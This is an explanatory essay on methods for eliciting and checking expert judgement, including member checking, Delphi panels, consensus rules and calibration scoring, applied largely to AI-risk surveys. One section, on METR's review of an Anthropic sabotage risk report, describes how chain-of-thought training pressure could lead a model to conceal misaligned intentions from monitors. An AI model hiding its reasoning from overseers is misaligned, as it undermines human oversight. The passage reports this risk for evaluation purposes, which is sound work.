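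In some studies the check did lead to changes. In *Understanding changes and stability in the long-term use of technologies by seniors*, researchers posted each participant a summary after every interview. When one woman said that they had misinterpreted her, they discussed it with her and took her objection into account. In *Navigating concurrent public health emergencies*, researchers worked through the findings with six participants, using construction paper, posterboard and markers. They revised concepts that did not fit the participants' experience and merged others that overlapped. Perhaps people find more to correct when they have to work with the findings than when they only have to approve them.

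*The dual meaning of trustworthiness* describes the tangible benefits of member checking as still unclear. That seems fair for long transcripts, but the case for member checking is probably stronger in a short expert survey, because a one-paragraph summary takes a minute to read and a single misread answer can change the published count.

### What 25 AI researchers could review

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Researchers at the leading companies tended to take the idea of explosive progress more seriously than academics did.

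The interviewers tried to prevent misreadings by defining each technical term when it first came up. They defined AI systems that automate AI research broadly, as any system able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing the most advanced models, to avoid steering participants towards one scenario. An interviewer can prevent misreadings more easily than someone who sends out a form, but only if the definitions are clear.

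Field and colleagues gave participants 48 hours after the interview to adjust or withdraw their answers and to ask for a copy of the recording or transcript. Participants could also review their quotations before publication. They were anonymous by default, which reduces the pressure on someone whose employer might dislike an answer.

However, reviewing quotations does not check the study's numbers. Field and colleagues produced the charts by having Claude sort participants by their positions, using the anonymised transcripts. Of the 20 people with a clear answer on whether companies would release models able to do AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected a public release. A participant can approve a quotation about commercial pressure and still object to being counted among those who expected a public release. The 48-hour window doesn't help much, because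 people can correct what they remember saying but don't yet know how the researchers will classify it.

One more sentence would be enough to check the classification: "We have counted you as expecting companies to keep these models internal; is that right?" Asking all 25 participants would take little work and would check the figure that readers are most likely to repeat.

### Showing experts what their numbers imply

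Probabilities need a further check, because analysts usually derive more from an expert's answers than the expert stated. Oakley's *Expert elicitation* describes the task as building a full probability distribution from a few simple judgements. Oakley and the statistician Tony O'Hagan developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a set of protocols and templates for doing this. The UK government's *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* covers four techniques for use with a single expert, including the bisection method, in which the expert repeatedly splits a range into parts she considers equally likely.

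Suppose a researcher asks an expert how many months it will be before a model can do a certain job. The expert gives a median of 12 months, meaning she thinks earlier and later are equally likely. She then splits each half into two equally likely parts, which gives a 25% chance of less than 6 months and a 25% chance of more than 24.

The analyst now fits a curve through these three points. A common choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The quartiles are a factor of two from the median, so the standard deviation on the logarithmic scale is ln 2 / 0.674, or about 1.03. Three months is a factor of four below the median, which is ln 4 / 1.03 = 1.35 standard deviations. About 9% of a bell curve lies more than 1.35 standard deviations below its centre. The expert's answers therefore imply a 9% chance that the model can do the job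 within three months, and a similar calculation gives a 6% chance that it takes more than five years.

She stated neither number, so the researcher should read both back to her. If 9% seems far too high to her, she can move her lower quartile or ask for a different curve. O'Hagan, in *SHELF*, recommends an online tool called MATCH, which shows how the fitted distribution changes as the expert's median and quartiles change. The expert can adjust these values until the whole curve looks right to her.

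The choice of curve matters most for unlikely events. The lognormal and the log-logistic, another standard curve, both fit the expert's three answers exactly. But the log-logistic gives a 1.9% chance that the model can do the job within one month, compared with 0.8% for the lognormal. Her answers can't show which curve is right, so the researcher has to ask her about the first month if a safety decision depends on it.

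Even a single number can have implications that surprise the person who gave it. If an expert puts the chance of some accident at 5% a year, and the risk is constant and independent from year to year, the chance of at least one accident in ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. She may find 5% reasonable and 40% absurd. She then has to change one of the two figures or reject the assumptions, but the arithmetic doesn't determine which.

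When an expert gives two conflicting estimates, the researcher should show her both and let her decide how to resolve the conflict. Saying "Your 40% looks high, given your 5%" pushes her to lower the 40%. The same applies to conflicting answers in a survey. An expert who says that a model could replace a junior colleague, but also that it can't manage week-long tasks, could change either answer. If the researcher asks only about the first, the expert is more likely to change that one.

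### Following up on one side

Suppose 20 people in a survey of 100 mean to answer "yes" and 80 mean to answer "no". Three of the 20 tick "no" by mistake, and eight of the 80 tick "yes" by mistake. The first count of "yes" answers is therefore 17 + 8 = 25.

If the researcher re-asks only the 25 people who ticked "yes", the eight who made a mistake correct it and the count falls to 17, but the three people who ticked "no" by mistake are still missed. If the researcher re-asks everyone, all eleven mistakes are corrected and the count is 20, which is correct. Re-asking only the people who ticked "no" would give 28.

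So far there is no pressure on anyone. Suppose next that four of the people who hold "yes", and ticked it, retract when someone from management contacts them:

| Procedure | Count of "yes" | Error |
|---|---|---|
| First answers only | 25 | 5 too high |
| Re-ask the people who ticked "yes" | 17 | 3 too low |
| Re-ask everyone | 20 | None |
| Re-ask the people who ticked "yes"; four retract under pressure | 13 | 7 too low |
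| Re-ask everyone; the same four retract | 16 | 4 too low |

One-sided follow-up improves the count when there is no pressure, since 17 is closer to the truth than 25. But it corrects only mistaken "yes" answers, so the result can be too low but never too high. If *a* people ticked "no" by mistake and *r* people retract a correct "yes" under pressure, the count is *a* + *r* below the truth. In this example, three retractions are enough to make the follow-up worse than doing nothing. If "yes" means that a model is dangerous, the error also favours a company that wants to release it.

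The case for selective follow-up is still quite strong. In the example, people who hold "yes" are slightly more likely to tick the wrong box than people who hold "no" (3 in 20 against 8 in 80). Yet 8 of the 25 ticks for "yes" are mistakes, or 32%, compared with 3 of the 75 ticks for "no", or 4%, because far more people hold "no" and can slip. A researcher with time for only 25 conversations would find eight mistakes among the people who ticked "yes", but on average just one among 25 who ticked "no". There is also good reason to contact people whose answers are visibly inconsistent. It makes sense to start with these two groups, but that doesn't justify treating the other answers as correct.

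The simplest remedy is to also contact a random sample of the people who gave the other answer. If the researcher re-asks 25 of the 75 people who ticked "no" and finds one mistake, that suggests about three among all 75, which brings the estimate from 17 back up to 20. Such a sample is unreliable, since it has a 29% chance of missing all three. In Anthropic's survey, only eleven people gave the other answer, so the company could have written to all of them.

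It also helps to set a rule for which answers to query before they arrive, because without one, researchers tend to find an answer odd when it is unwelcome. For example, the researcher could contact everyone whose answers to two particular questions conflict, in either direction. That would include people who think a model can't do a junior colleague's job but say it handles week-long tasks alone, and people who say the reverse.

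Who asks also matters. Birt and colleagues note that people may find it hard to disagree with a researcher's interpretation in the researcher's presence, and an employee may find it even harder to disagree with someone responsible for the release. The person asking should be an outsider, or at least a colleague with no stake in the result, and should preferably use a script that makes it as easy to keep an answer as to change it.

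The researcher should keep the first answer, the exact message sent, the reply in the respondent's own words, and the final answer to the original question. A reviewer who did not conduct the follow-up can then decide whether each change reflects a misreading, a correction or a change of mind. Written records won't reveal all pressure on the respondent, but they show what she was told and whether she ever answered the question.

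### How METR's questions corrected Anthropic's answer

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes a follow-up that made the record more accurate and less favourable to Anthropic. The company had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 contributing to a catastrophe through its own harmful actions, partly on the grounds that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks.

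Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A company can read it for signs of bad intentions. But if the company penalises a model in training for writing down such intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still having them. A chain of thought that shows no bad intentions is then weaker evidence that the model is harmless.

METR therefore sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including one that the model had not received such penalties. Because of an internal miscommunication, Anthropic initially indicated that there had been negligible training pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

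METR's request for details probably helped, since people can confirm an assumption from memory but usually have to look something up to describe it. METR also had no reason to prefer the reassuring answer. And the question was about something that had already happened at Anthropic, so there was evidence for the company to find. Experts surveyed about what a model might do with better tools in three months have no such evidence to check, so following up can only mean asking them to think again.

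The correction affected METR's own assessment. METR considered it a significant issue that a model might hide misaligned goals without writing about them, especially after this kind of training pressure. It still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities.

METR also wanted to check the company's answers against what individual employees believed. It asked to interview people who had not seen the completed checklist, so that they could not repeat its answers. Anthropic openly called for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately to talk one-to-one. This is a good design for detecting pressure or misrepresentation, but METR had done only one interview when it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is weak evidence.

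METR reported that an earlier version of its review had raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the final version raised 9 minor and 3 significant ones. These figures don't show exactly how many problems Anthropic fixed, because some of the final issues were new. METR could not publish the checklist answers, so outsiders know that Anthropic corrected one answer but can't compare its original and corrected versions.

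METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a later report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6: the February 11 version and a revised version it received on March 3. It published the reviews separately, each with an appendix on the differences between them, so readers can see how METR's assessment changed when Anthropic revised its report.

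## Delphi rounds and the meaning of consensus

In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The organisers ask every expert to reconsider, including those whose first answers were convenient, which avoids the problem of one-sided follow-up. But the summary also shows each expert what most of the others think. Some will move towards the majority because they have learned something, and others only because it is the majority.

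### From bomb estimates to modern panels

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at RAND, an American research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. In a 1963 paper, they described an experiment from about ten years earlier. They had asked seven experts to imagine themselves as Soviet planners and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to reduce American arms production by a given amount. The experts answered a series of questionnaires without meeting. Between rounds, Dalkey and Helmer passed on facts and considerations that individual experts had raised. The largest estimate was about a hundred times the smallest at first and about twice the smallest by the end, but nobody ever found out whether the final estimates were accurate.

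*Scalable Delphi* (2026), which tries out panels made up of language models, credits Dalkey and Helmer and a later review by Gene Rowe and George Wright with the principles that researchers still follow. A typical study has four steps:

1. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
2. The organisers compile the answers and reasons without names.
3. Every expert sees the compilation and can revise.
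4. The organisers repeat the process until they reach a stopping rule.

Because experts answer separately, the first person to speak can't set the range for everyone else. Anonymity allows a junior researcher to contradict a professor, and the professor to change her mind without embarrassment. Controlled feedback means the organisers decide what the panel sees, which keeps the exchange on topic but gives the organisers a lot of influence. If they leave a minority's best argument out of the summary, the other experts won't see it.

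A Delphi study can stop after a fixed number of rounds, when answers stop changing, or when agreement reaches a required level. The last is the riskiest choice, because the organisers keep asking until people agree. It is better to fix the number of rounds in advance and report whatever agreement there is at the end.

### Panels that don't have to agree

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi. Experts look into a question and each give a private first answer. They then discuss the answers, usually with a facilitator, and each give a private second answer. An analyst combines the second answers mathematically.

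The discussion is supposed to give the experts the same understanding of the question, but they don't need to agree on the answer. If two of them disagree about how often a cyberattack succeeds because one is picturing a dentist's office and the other a bank, the discussion should remove that disagreement. If they disagree because one thinks criminals are slow to adopt new tools, they may still disagree afterwards, and the final estimate should reflect this. A live discussion is less anonymous, since people can hear who is defending which view.

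A policy Delphi looks for disagreement. Murray Turoff proposed it in 1970 for questions that have no single correct answer, such as what a government should do. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a policy Delphi on the future of AI regulation in Europe. The researchers invited 203 policymakers, academics, think-tank staff and people from industry. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 the second, but only 12 answered both.

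The panel rated separately how likely and how desirable various policies were. The experts tended to rate policies they found desirable, such as more citizen participation, as less likely. Forecasts alone would not have shown this gap, and recommendations alone might have given the impression that the panel expected governments to follow them.

Ojanen and colleagues did not show the panel the first-round results in full, and they let new people join for the second round. They acknowledge that this breaks with established practice. The approach makes sense if the aim is to collect as many views as possible, but it means the study can't show whether anyone changed their mind after reading someone else's argument. The panel did broadly agree that implementation and enforcement will matter more than technical details or scope in determining whether European AI rules last. That agreement is perhaps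 more credible than usual, because the researchers weren't trying to produce it.

### Ten ratings, four rules

Consensus in a Delphi study means that panel members agree according to a stated numerical rule. Researchers choose different rules, so the same answers can count as consensus under one rule but not another.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) defines consensus on a five-point scale as at least 90% of ratings within one point of the median and more than 60% exactly on it. The study's supplement gives the second threshold as 50%, and the figure captions mention only the 90% test. Ojanen and colleagues combined neighbouring categories and defined high consensus as more than 80% of the panel choosing, for example, a 4 or a 5.

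Suppose ten experts rate how vulnerable hospitals are to some AI risk. One chooses 3, six choose 4 and three choose 5, so the median is 4.

| Rule | Ratings that count | Consensus? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% within one point of the median | 10 of 10 | Yes |
| The same, and more than 50% on the median | 6 of 10 on the median | Yes |
| The same, and more than 60% on the median | 6 of 10 on the median | No |
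| More than 80% choose 4 or 5 | 9 of 10 | Yes |

The panel fails only one rule, and would pass it if a single expert changed their rating from 5 to 4. A reader who saw only "no consensus" might wrongly conclude that the experts disagree about hospitals. The requirement that many ratings be exactly on the median is still useful. Without it, a panel split almost evenly between 3, 4 and 5 would count as agreeing, which Saeri and colleagues considered too relaxed. Publishing the number of experts who chose each rating would best protect readers from being misled.

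Stability means that answers have stopped changing between rounds, which can happen without consensus. For example, half of a panel might choose 1 and the other half 5 in both rounds. The totals can also stay the same while individuals change their minds, as when one expert moves from 3 to 4 and another from 4 to 3. To find out whether experts have settled on a view, researchers therefore need to compare each person's answers across rounds.

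Experts can agree and give stable answers without being right, but researchers sometimes use consensus or stability as a substitute for accuracy when they have nothing better. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026) describes a three-round Delphi in which experienced software engineers ranked pieces of code by how easy they were to understand. The researchers used the resulting stable ranking as their "approximation of ground truth". This is fairly reasonable, because how easy code is to understand depends on how easy programmers find it. Agreement is a much weaker substitute when the question is whether a criminal group can break into a hospital's network, because the answer doesn't depend on what experts think.

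### A panel of 272 experts on 24 AI risks

Saeri and colleagues ran their study in three monthly rounds from September to November 2025. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries, each with at least two years of relevant work or three substantive contributions to research on AI risk. They invited 826 people from a database and through referrals, and 163 of them took part. The rest came through a public sign-up form and professional networks. They acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts.

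Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, except in one question about their top concerns. The number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they rated the vulnerability of seven kinds of actor, such as AI developers and users, and of 14 sectors of the economy. They also rated how responsible each kind of actor was for dealing with the risk. In later rounds they saw histograms of the group's ratings, other experts' anonymous comments, and summaries of those comments.

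To estimate severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage, such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts did this for two scenarios covering the five years to late 2030. In "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

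The five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual had the following average probabilities of catastrophic harm:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

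Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks averaged at least 10%. With pragmatic mitigations, only five stayed above 10%, including environmental harm and inequality, but every risk still averaged 5% or more.

Catastrophic harm can mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a 21% chance of it is not a 21% chance of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues call the 10% line a descriptive reference level and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move risks across it. False information is among the five most severe risks, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, so it may not belong above the line. Readers also cannot combine the 18 figures into a chance that at least one catastrophe happens, because the panel never estimated that and the risks overlap.

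Saeri and colleagues applied their consensus rule only to vulnerability and responsibility. For severity, they averaged the experts' probabilities. An average of 21.5% could result from every expert saying about 21.5%, or from four-fifths saying 5% and the rest saying 87.5%.

The confidence interval gives a rough idea of how divided the experts were. For dangerous capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5% and the interval runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, which implies a standard error of about 2.4 points. If all 120 experts who claimed knowledge of that risk answered, the standard deviation of their individual answers was about 2.4 × √120, or 27 points. It would be somewhat lower if fewer answered. A standard deviation larger than the average means that many experts must have been well below 21.5% and a minority far above it. This fits the study's remark that experts diverged sharply on how much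 probability to give to catastrophe.

The experts agreed much more about who is exposed. They reached consensus in 81% of cases where an actor's median rating was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". The difference seems to be real, because the 90% test is stricter at the top of the scale and the experts still passed it more often. Only ratings of 4 and 5 are within one point of a median of 5, whereas ratings of 2, 3 and 4 are within one point of a median of 3. However, the requirement that more than half of the ratings be on the median is met automatically at the top, because a median of 5 already means that more than half chose 5.

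### Misunderstandings after three rounds

The team's forum summary, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, leads with the 18 risks above 10%. It lists no comments on the copy posted to LessWrong, a forum whose readers often dispute such estimates, so the panel's own comments are a better source of objections.

One expert asked whether to estimate all the harm from biased AI systems or only the harm they add compared with a world without AI. If a bank replaces a biased loan officer with an equally biased AI system, the first measure counts all the harm from the system's bias and the second counts none. Another expert asked for a new category of actor for people who are refused a loan or a job because of an AI system's decision. The survey already had one, "affected stakeholder", which the expert seems to have overlooked or understood differently.

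The question about the welfare of AI systems worked least well. None of the harms on the severity scale could happen to an AI system, so the instructions told experts to use the column on human rights and adjust it. Their comments showed that they found this difficult and disagreed about whether they were assigning responsibility for harm to AI systems or to humans. Saeri and colleagues left these results out of their main figures.

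Written feedback can expose such misunderstandings, but the organisers of a Delphi study have to notice them among hundreds of comments and clarify the question before the next round, whereas a facilitator in a live discussion can settle what "harm" means within a minute. Once the question has been clarified, the earlier answers are no longer comparable with the later ones.

Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. That is a good rate for such a long survey, and one reason may be that panel members could become authors. The paper has 188 authors. Five formed the core research team, and many of the others took part as experts. The methods section does not mention an offer of authorship, so it is unclear whether the experts knew about it when they gave their ratings.

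### What an untouched answer shows

To save experts time, Saeri and colleagues filled in each person's earlier answers in the later rounds, and the experts could keep or change them. The average expert claimed knowledge of about eight risks, each with 28 ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, which made more than 200 ratings per round, not counting severity.

An answer that doesn't change between rounds is hard to interpret. The expert may have read the comments, thought again and kept her rating, or she may have only glanced at the histogram. She may also have concentrated on the few risks she cares about and clicked through the rest.

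If 30 of 100 experts would change a certain rating on reconsidering it, but only 50 of the 100 reconsider, some of those changes will be missed. Assuming the 30 are split evenly between those who reconsider and those who don't, 15 experts change their rating and 85 leave it alone. The rating looks 85% stable, but the figure would be 70% if everyone had reconsidered. Only 35 of the 85 apparent confirmations come from experts who reconsidered the rating.

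Pre-filled answers probably also reduce conformity, because moving towards the majority takes more effort than keeping a previous answer. If a panel converges anyway, at least some members must have decided to change their answers. Pre-filling therefore weakens the evidence that opinions had stopped changing more than the evidence that they had converged.

The organisers could tell these cases apart with little extra effort. They could ask experts to tick "keep" for each rating they want to leave unchanged, or leave a random tenth of the ratings blank and check whether experts give the same answers again. They could also ask anyone whose rating is far from the median to explain in a sentence why they are keeping it.

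Researchers can also test directly whether experts read what they are asked to review. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe giving an expert a set of cyber-risk estimates after falsifying three of them and rewriting the reasons to match. They had warned the expert that the set might contain false values. In all three cases, the expert's feedback was closer to the original estimate than to the false one. The test involved only one reviewer and three estimates, and the warning probably made the expert more careful than usual. Still, it provides some evidence that the expert considered the other estimates before approving them, which an untouched pre-filled answer does not.

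### Nine experts, fifty estimates each

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used the IDEA protocol to estimate how much AI adds to the risk of cyberattacks. They built nine models of different kinds of attack but gave only one to a human panel, because the work was so demanding. That model covered a gang of about ten criminals who use ransomware to extort small and medium-sized companies.

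The experts estimated ten factors in the model, such as the number of gangs, how often each attacks, and the chance of succeeding at a given step. They estimated each factor for five AI systems of increasing ability. The researchers defined each system by the hardest task it could solve on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems). Each expert therefore made 50 estimates, giving for each one a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts also gave their reasons. They did all this twice, and between the rounds they had an online workshop led by forecasters with strong track records.

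The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. With so few people, one unusual expert can noticeably change the average. The researchers might have recruited more experts if they had asked less of them, but then they could not have shown how the estimates depend on the AI system's ability.

Murray and colleagues report mainly how the panel's estimates differed between experts, rather than how they moved between rounds. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI system became more capable. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a number of attackers has no such limit. But it also seems likely that nobody really knows how an AI system's ability to solve a very hard exercise would affect actual crime.

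Two odd sets of answers suggest that not every expert used the information provided. One expert apparently ignored the starting figure for a world without AI and gave a value a third of its size. Another gave the same estimate for all five AI systems on one factor. Both may have had good reasons, but a facilitator should ask about answers like these. The researchers also tested language models as substitute experts. They found that a further round made no significant difference to the quality of the models' estimates, and used only one.

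Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts expressed more uncertainty when their best guesses were further from the group's average. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between this distance and the width of her ranges. They called this "coherence to consensus". The scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38.

A low score can mean that an expert is stubborn or that she knows something the others don't. If she has spent years negotiating with ransomware gangs and they have not, she is right to be confident even though she disagrees with them. Murray and colleagues recognise this limit. They assume the experts have equal access to information, and note that the whole group might be far from the truth.

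Since IDEA does not require agreement, the researchers needed a way to combine conflicting estimates. They preserved the disagreement by running a simulation that repeatedly picked one expert at random, drew values for all the factors from that expert's estimates, and calculated the resulting damage. A minority of very high outcomes raised the average damage above three-quarters of the simulated outcomes. Pressing the panel to agree would probably have removed those high outcomes. It is unknown whether they were right, but a company deciding how much to spend on safeguards would want to know about them.

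### Why experts converge

Under certain conditions, there is good reason to trust a panel more if its members started far apart and ended up close together. They have heard the counterarguments, so the views that survived should be better than what any of them began with.

Convergence between Delphi rounds is informative only if the experts started with different information. An evaluator who knows what a model can do and an incident responder who knows how attackers get caught can correct each other. Experts who have all read the same five reports have little to exchange, so their convergence mostly reflects their preferences.

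The experts must also have changed their estimates because of that information. Suppose five of them estimate what share of attacks will succeed, and the true figure is 50%. In the second round, either everyone moves halfway towards the median, or the two with the highest estimates, who have seen data from real attacks, convince the others to raise theirs.

| | Estimates (%) | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
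| First round | 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 | 55 points | 20% |
| Everyone moves halfway to the median | 12.5, 15, 20, 30, 40 | 27.5 points | 20% |
| The three lowest learn from the two highest | 30, 35, 40, 40, 60 | 30 points | 40% |

When everyone moves towards the median, the range falls by about half and the median stays where it was. The mean drops from 27% to 23.5%, further from the truth, so the experts agree more without having learned anything new. When the better-informed experts hold their position and the others move, the range also falls by about half, but the median gets much closer to 50%. Readers can't tell which of these happened if a report mentions only how much the range narrowed. The researchers need to publish who moved, in which direction, and why.

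Even this is not conclusive, because a persuasive argument can be wrong. If the two experts with the highest estimates had misread their data, the others would have repeated their error.

Saeri and colleagues state that the Delphi method mitigates both conformity and the influence of status. This seems right about status, since people can't defer to a famous professor if they don't know which comment is hers. The claim about conformity is more doubtful, because a histogram shows experts where the majority is and whether they are alone at the far end.

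Some members of that panel resisted the majority view. One was surprised that so few others saw a high risk of toxic content in arts and entertainment, and cited a news investigation as evidence. Another dismissed the view that biased AI comes from developers' choices of data as "hand-waving", and argued that users should carry more of the responsibility. Saeri and colleagues selected these comments for clarity and variety, so they don't show how common resistance was.

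Finally, the panel must have the same members at the end as at the beginning. Suppose 20 experts rate a risk, with 12 choosing 4, four choosing 5 and four choosing 1. Only 16 of the 20, or 80%, are within one point of the median, so there is no consensus. If three of the four who chose 1 then drop out and nobody changes their rating, 16 of the remaining 17, or 94%, are within one point of the median, and 12 are on it. The panel now meets even the strictest version of Saeri and colleagues' rule.

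In this example, 15% of the panel leaves, which is less than the 21% who missed at least one round of the 272-expert study. People also drop out because they are busy, so the 21% figure doesn't show that dissenters left that study. Comparing the first-round ratings of those who left and those who stayed would help show whether they did. Saeri and colleagues have put their data online, so outsiders may be able to make this comparison. Dissenters may be especially likely to leave if they find the questions badly framed, because they would have to answer the same questions again in every further round.

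### Experiments on accuracy

Researchers have tested the Delphi method on questions with known answers to measure whether the extra rounds helped. In Rowe and Wright's 1999 review of these experiments, Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of individual answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that the method beat other structured procedures.

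The comparison with simple averages is encouraging, but too few studies compare Delphi with discussion groups to be confident in the result. Neither result transfers easily to AI risk. Many of the experiments used students rather than experts, and asked about facts one can look up in an almanac. The feedback was often just a median or a range, without the arguments a real panel would exchange.

An earlier review by Fred Woudenberg, from 1991, was much more negative. He found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other methods of collecting judgements. He concluded that panels reach consensus mainly because members feel pressure to conform when they see the statistical summary of the group's answers.

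The two reviews disagree about accuracy, but a panel can conform and still become more accurate. If people who know little move towards the group more readily than people who know a lot, the average will improve even if nobody has learned from an argument. This works only if more knowledgeable people are also more confident. Software developers in METR's trial felt faster with AI when they were slower, which is a reason to doubt that confidence matches knowledge when people judge AI.

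The feedback a panel sees between rounds also seems to matter. In an experiment published in 1996, Rowe and Wright gave some participants their fellow members' reasons and gave others only a statistical summary. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less, but the changes they made tended to improve accuracy. So the feedback that produces the most agreement may not produce the best estimates. Saeri and colleagues gave their experts histograms and reasons together, so it is hard to tell which of the two led people to change their judgements. They could have separated the effects by showing a random half of the panel only the reasons in the second round and adding the histograms in the third.

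## Testing whether experts are calibrated

The experiments on the Delphi method scored groups on questions with known answers, and researchers can score individual experts the same way. If an expert has given each of fifty events a 20% chance, about ten of them should happen. If thirty happen, researchers have less reason to trust her next 20% estimate.

### Calibration, informativeness and the Brier score

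Suppose three experts forecast which of 100 hacking exercises a new model will solve, and it solves 50. Ana gave every exercise a 50% chance. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish between the exercises. Ben gave half of the exercises a 90% chance and the other half 10%. The model solved 45 of the 50 he thought likely and 5 of the 50 he thought unlikely, so he is perfectly calibrated too. His forecasts are also more informative, meaning that his probabilities are closer to 0% or 100%. Carla divided the exercises as Ben did, but gave them 100% and 0%. Her forecasts are the most informative, but she is overconfident, because she was certain about every exercise and wrong about ten.

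The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower scores are better. Ben was off by 0.1 on 90 exercises and by 0.9 on ten, so his score is (90 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.09. Ana's is 0.25 and Carla's is 0.10. Carla is miscalibrated and still does far better than Ana, so an expert can have a good Brier score without being calibrated.

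The score gives experts a reason to be honest. An expert who believes an event has probability *q* but states *p* expects a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². This is lowest when *p* = *q*, so she can't expect to gain by exaggerating or hedging. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

An expert can estimate a quantity, such as the number of attacks in a year, by giving a range that she is 90% sure contains the true value. Suppose she gives ten such ranges and only five contain the true value. A calibrated expert misses each time with probability 10%, so if the questions are independent, her chance of missing at least five is the sum of C(10, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(10−*k*) for *k* from 5 to 10, which is about 0.16%. The expert who missed five is therefore almost certainly overconfident.

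A ten-question test often misses milder overconfidence. A calibrated expert has a 26% chance of getting eight or fewer right, so a score of eight is no cause for concern. But an expert whose "90%" ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time will score at least seven in about 65% of such tests.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke developed the classical model to weight experts by how well they do on seed questions, whose answers the researcher knows or soon will. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the standard version:

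1. For every seed question, the expert gives three values. She thinks the truth has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one, and a 95% chance of being below the highest.
2. The three values create four bins, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. These expected shares are *p*, and the shares the analyst observes over *N* questions are *s*.
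3. The analyst measures the mismatch as 2*N*·*I*(*s*, *p*), where *I*(*s*, *p*) is the sum of *s* ln(*s*/*p*) over the four bins.
4. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least this large. It is a p-value, and approximates the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly.
5. For the information score, the analyst takes a range wide enough for the true value and all the experts' answers, plus 10% on each side. If *r* is the share of this range that a bin occupies, the score for one question is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*r*), which the analyst averages over the seed questions.
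6. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of her two scores. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst sets the cut-off where the combined forecast itself scores best on the seed questions.

Suppose the range on a typical question is 0 to 100. A cautious expert answers 10, 35 and 80, and a confident one answers 20, 30 and 40. The confident expert's information score is 0.05 ln(0.05/0.2) + 2 × 0.45 ln(0.45/0.1) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.6), or about 1.16. On ten seed questions, they might do as follows, taking the typical question as the average:

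| | Truths in each bin | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious expert | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 94% |
| Confident expert | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.006 | 1.16 | 6% |

The confident expert is seven times as informative but gets very little weight, because calibration scores can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, while information scores rarely differ that much. With a cut-off of 0.05, she would get no weight.

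A few people can end up with nearly all the weight. *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients* describes nine clinicians who answered 14 seed questions. Only two, both surgical residents, scored above 0.05, and together they received 93% of the weight. They also expected fewer deaths than the others, so the weighted estimates of 30-day mortality ranged from 12% to 51% across the cases, compared with 21% to 63% when everyone counted equally.

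Some of these differences are due to luck. The p-values of perfectly calibrated experts are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so one such expert might score 0.9 and another 0.1. If the two are equally informative, the first gets nine times the weight of the second.

### Does weighting by performance help?

There are strong reasons to test experts. In *Expert elicitation: using the classical model to validate experts' judgments*, Colson and Cooke (2018) looked at 33 professional studies from 2006 to March 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. The case for using the results to weight experts' judgements is weaker.

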